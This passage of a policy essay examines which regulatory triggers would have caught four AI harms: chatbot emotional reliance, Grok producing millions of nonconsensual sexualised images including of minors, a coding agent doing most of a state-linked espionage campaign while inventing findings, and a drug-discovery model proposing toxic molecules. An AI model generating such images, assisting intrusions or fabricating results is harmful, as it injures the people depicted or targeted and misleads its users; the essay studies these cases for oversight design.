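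OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and that state policy should apply to the whole industry. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true. The suits follow Meta's $18 billion settlement of claims over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states could therefore reuse a legal strategy from social media without waiting for a law on chatbots.

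### California's companion-chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to any chatbot that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law is about companion chatbots, but its main definition describes an ability, so a general assistant can fall under it even if its developer never meant it to be a companion. The exceptions do depend on use, such as those for bots used only for customer service or technical help.

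The law has no compute, revenue or user threshold, so a two-person company has the same duties as OpenAI. An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it has a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring people at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. An operator that never checks ages may know of few minors, which weakens these protections.

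From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. As with other incident counts, a higher number could mean that an operator has more users in distress or that it is better at recognising them. An earlier version of the bill also required regular third-party audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Those audits could have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The final text omits them but lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

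The use-agnostic triggers were slower to address emotional reliance. Compute thresholds covered some of the models involved but did not show how people used them. OpenAI's capability thresholds did not include emotional reliance, and the company announced only in October 2025 that it would add this to its standard safety tests. A suicide linked to a chatbot would not normally be a reportable incident under California's SB 53, although the EU's broader definition might cover it. The EU's user threshold brought in ChatGPT's search service, whose duties include assessing risks to mental well-being, but only about 16 months after OpenAI had acknowledged the new pattern of use.

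### Sexualised images of real people

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces the second case to December 2017, when Reddit users put celebrities' faces onto pornographic images with a small face-swapping model. By 2019, an app that "undressed" women in photographs had more than 95,000 active users. People later made tens of thousands of variants of open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion to produce intimate images. General chatbots then made special software unnecessary.

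In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok published the results as replies on X. This use was already known; Ding and colleagues cite a press report about it from May 2025. By January 3 the wave of requests was international news, and Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards".

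Because the images were public, outsiders could count them. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on January 5, analysed over 20,000 images. It found that 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women, and that 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The New York Times (2026) later estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced just over 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. About 23,000 of those images were of children.

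Neither a compute threshold nor a capability test would have drawn attention to the use of xAI's image tool to undress strangers. Epoch AI's estimate put Grok-3 well above 10^26 FLOP, so regulators had hardly overlooked xAI. But training compute does not show whether an image tool will refuse such a request, and older, much smaller models could already do this. The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied by then but were not yet enforceable.

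X's size mattered more, because its user numbers already placed it under the DSA's strictest duties. These include assessing the risks of a new feature before launch if it could critically affect the service. On January 26 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had done this for Grok, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The duty covers illegal content and harm to users in general, so the people who wrote the DSA in 2022 did not have to foresee a chatbot that undresses people.

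But the duty had not prevented the harm. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. A trigger based on scale can therefore require a company to look for unexpected uses, but the company does the assessment itself and can leave out the relevant product, as X did.

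### The limits of the UK's law, and the EU's new ban

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation on January 12 (Ofcom, 2026). By January 15, X had announced measures to stop Grok's account from creating such images. It is hard to know how much Ofcom contributed, because other governments were also acting. For example, the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) mentions a ban in Malaysia. The measures were incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images after users said the people shown had not consented.

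The UK's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content, search services and pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could therefore investigate the images on X, but not the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app. Different rules applied to the same chatbot depending on where somebody typed the request. The UK's privacy regulator could investigate both X and xAI, because data protection law applies to personal photographs whatever a company does with them. From February 6, a separate law made it a crime to create or request such images. By October, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and had not reached a decision.

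The EU also added a new rule to the digital omnibus amendments. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. In practice, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers need adequate technical safeguards before they sell a system in the EU. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of yearly turnover.

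This closes the kind of gap Ofcom described, because it applies to standalone apps as well as social networks. In principle, it also covers small sites that a user threshold would miss. On the day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but Vergnolle reasonably asks whether Europe needed another prohibition or better enforcement of existing law.

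### Coding agents in real intrusions

In February 2025, Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code, a coding agent built to write and repair software. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, described a more ambitious operation, which Anthropic attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

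The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. The model exaggerated findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, the people using the AI wanted an intrusion.

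Anthropic's own monitoring detected the activity in mid-September. The company spent ten days investigating, closed the accounts, warned the organisations affected and informed the authorities. The public learned of it about two months after detection. Some security researchers complained that the report contained too little technical detail for anyone else to confirm it. A US House committee then asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that evidence of AI in real cyberattacks had grown, but they too relied on security analyses by AI companies.

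A compute threshold could only have marked the model as worth watching. The capability trigger came closer to applying, because Anthropic did test its models for hacking skills, but its policy at the time treated hacking as an area to study and set no formal threshold. A trigger based on user numbers would not have helped, since a few accounts did the damage. No American law required Anthropic to report the campaign. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and even then it would not have covered espionage that injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion.

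When attackers turned to coding agents, no new prohibition was needed because hacking was already a crime. But regulators lacked a reliable way to learn of this new use. A general duty to report serious misuse would have given them one without anyone having to predict how attackers would use the agents.

### A small model for designing drugs

The fourth case concerns a model that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used to propose new molecules for medicines. After a Swiss government laboratory invited the company's researchers to a conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons, they tested whether someone could misuse the model. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, reports that in less than six hours the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic,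 some of them known chemical weapons and others new. The researchers wrote that they had never considered this kind of misuse before the invitation.

The researchers made none of the substances. To turn a list of predictions into a weapon, somebody would still need the ingredients, the skill and a way to produce the chemical without being poisoned or caught. The demonstration shows that a cheap model can help with one step, which is less than some accounts of it suggest.

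None of the thresholds in the laws described earlier would have covered this model, which ran on a server in the company's office. At full speed, one Nvidia A100 chip would need about ten years to reach 10^23 operations, the American threshold for biological sequence models, and about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. The company was far too small for a revenue or spending threshold, and there was no incident to report. The researchers did in effect run a capability test, but only because a conference organiser had asked the right question.

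The EU's list of high-risk purposes would not have covered it either, since designing medicines is not on the list. The most relevant law was an arms control treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans any toxic chemical made or kept for a prohibited purpose, including chemicals nobody has invented yet. Although this rule depends entirely on use, it covers unexpected cases because it describes the purpose broadly instead of listing substances. But it applies to the person who makes a weapon and does not require a software developer to check a model. Urbina and colleagues suggested voluntary steps, such as restricting access to models and setting up a hotline for reporting misuse to the authorities.

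### How companies find new uses

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can look for new uses in its logs. *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (2024) describes Anthropic's method for doing so without staff reading the conversations. An Anthropic model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. The system then groups similar summaries, names each group and discards any group that includes too few people. Analysts see only the remaining groups. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the correct mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy.

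The method doesn't require a list of uses to look for, so it can find uses nobody expected. Clio found people asking Claude to interpret dreams and give crossword hints. It also exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, whose individual requests had looked harmless.

Anthropic later used the same approach for *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025). OpenAI researchers worked with academic economists to classify messages automatically for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025).

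| Study | Conversations examined | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Clio* | 1 million | Software development was the most common use |
| Anthropic, support and companionship | About 4.5 million | 2.9 percent were emotional or personal; companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent |
| OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, emotional use | More than 3 million | Emotional use was concentrated among a small group of heavy users |
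| OpenAI, *How People Use ChatGPT* | About 1.1 million | 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection; about 4 percent concerned programming |

ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week when the last study appeared, so 1.9 percent is about 340 million messages a week.

The companies chose the questions, the categories and what to publish. *How People Use ChatGPT* covered only consumer accounts and left out users who gave their age as under 18, the group legislators worry about most with companion chatbots. Outsiders usually can't repeat such studies. Outsiders could count Grok's images only because Grok posted them in public, and nobody has a comparable count for its separate app. Even public data can be hard to get. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into such images by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. When people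 download a model and run it themselves, there may be no logs to study.

### A change in use as a trigger

A regulator could base a fifth trigger on these studies. SB 53 already requires developers to publish the intended uses of each new frontier model. A further rule might require large services to report any substantial or fast-growing use missing from that list. Legislators could write this rule without predicting such uses, but officials would have to interpret each use once it appeared in order to apply the rule.

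Sampling conversations would work best for detecting common uses. Suppose a service handles 500 million conversations a day, and one in 100,000 involves a new kind of harm. That is 5,000 harmful conversations a day, but a sample of one million would contain only about ten. If the privacy rules hid every group with fewer than 25 conversations, analysts would almost never see this one. A sample of four million would contain about 40, which would usually be enough to reveal the harm if the software grouped them together.

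Searching for a known kind of harm produces a different problem, false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. In the sample of one million, it would flag nine of the ten harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. Because less than 1 percent of its alarms would be for harmful conversations, an alarm may justify a closer look but not a restriction.

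Such a trigger would probably have given earlier notice of emotional reliance. xAI should have been able to see the wave of undressing requests in its logs within a day, though it would still have had to report it promptly. The trigger would have been much less useful against the espionage campaign, which involved only a handful of accounts and which Anthropic found by looking for misuse rather than by measuring popularity. It would not have helped with the drug-discovery model, which had no outside users whose behaviour could change.

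A company could also game the trigger by choosing broad categories. If it filed companionship under "personal advice", growth in companionship use would not show up separately. It could also keep fewer logs, which some business customers already insist on for good reasons. An independent auditor could check the categories on a sample, but each additional reader adds to the privacy risk, and people may stop asking for help if they think the state is watching. These drawbacks suggest limiting the duty to large services, reporting only grouped data, and using the results to start an inquiry.

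### General powers and specific laws

The Grok case offers the clearest comparison of speed between general powers and a specific ban. Ofcom made contact within days of the first international reports, and the Commission opened its investigation within about three weeks, both under laws that did not mention undressing people with AI. The EU's specific ban took another ten months to come into force. But neither investigation had led to a final decision or a penalty by early December.

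Specific laws did things that the general powers could not. The UK's new offence applies to the person who asks for an image, whatever tool they use. SB 243 specifies what a company must do when a user mentions suicide, while a duty to "assess systemic risks" leaves the company to decide. The case for use-based law is strong once a harm is known and the remedy is fairly clear. Use-agnostic duties are more valuable before then, when officials need information about a product and a legal basis for requesting it.

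Compute thresholds contributed very little in any of the four cases. Their supporters could fairly reply that the thresholds are meant for catastrophic risks, and that only the espionage campaign and the drug-discovery model come close to that level. The drug-discovery model is still a difficult example for them, because it involved one of the dangers they worry about most and used almost no compute.

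These cases can show how a trigger fails, but not how often. All four are well known because something alarming happened. If a capability test had led a developer to add a safeguard in time, there might have been no scandal. Some victims of the same kind of harm also get less attention than others. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexualised AI images on the forum 4chan, argues that earlier research overlooked ordinary victims because they are scattered, their images circulate less widely and the press rarely covers them. Publicity can also make a use seem more common than it is. A 2025 ranking in *Harvard Business Review*, based on online posts, put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI, but in the companies' logs they are a small minority.

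| Case | Training compute | Capability tests | Incidents | Deployment scale | Oversight that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Covered some models but did not reveal the use | Not in OpenAI's standard tests until it announced them in October 2025 | Families' lawsuits and press reports, not a legal reporting duty | EU designation of ChatGPT search in August 2026 | Federal inquiry, state lawsuits, SB 243 |
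| Sexualised images | Grok-3 above 10^26 on an outside estimate, but this did not reveal the use | No threshold for it | Users, journalists and researchers, within days of the surge | X already under the DSA's strictest duties | UK and EU investigations, UK offence, EU ban |
| Coding agents in intrusions | Could only mark the model as worth watching | Anthropic tested for hacking but had no formal threshold | Anthropic's monitoring, followed by voluntary disclosure | Missed | Closed accounts, warnings to targets, a request to testify in Congress |
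| Drug-discovery model | Far below every threshold | The developers' own experiment, not a legal or company trigger | No incident | Missed | Voluntary proposals; existing ban on chemical weapons |
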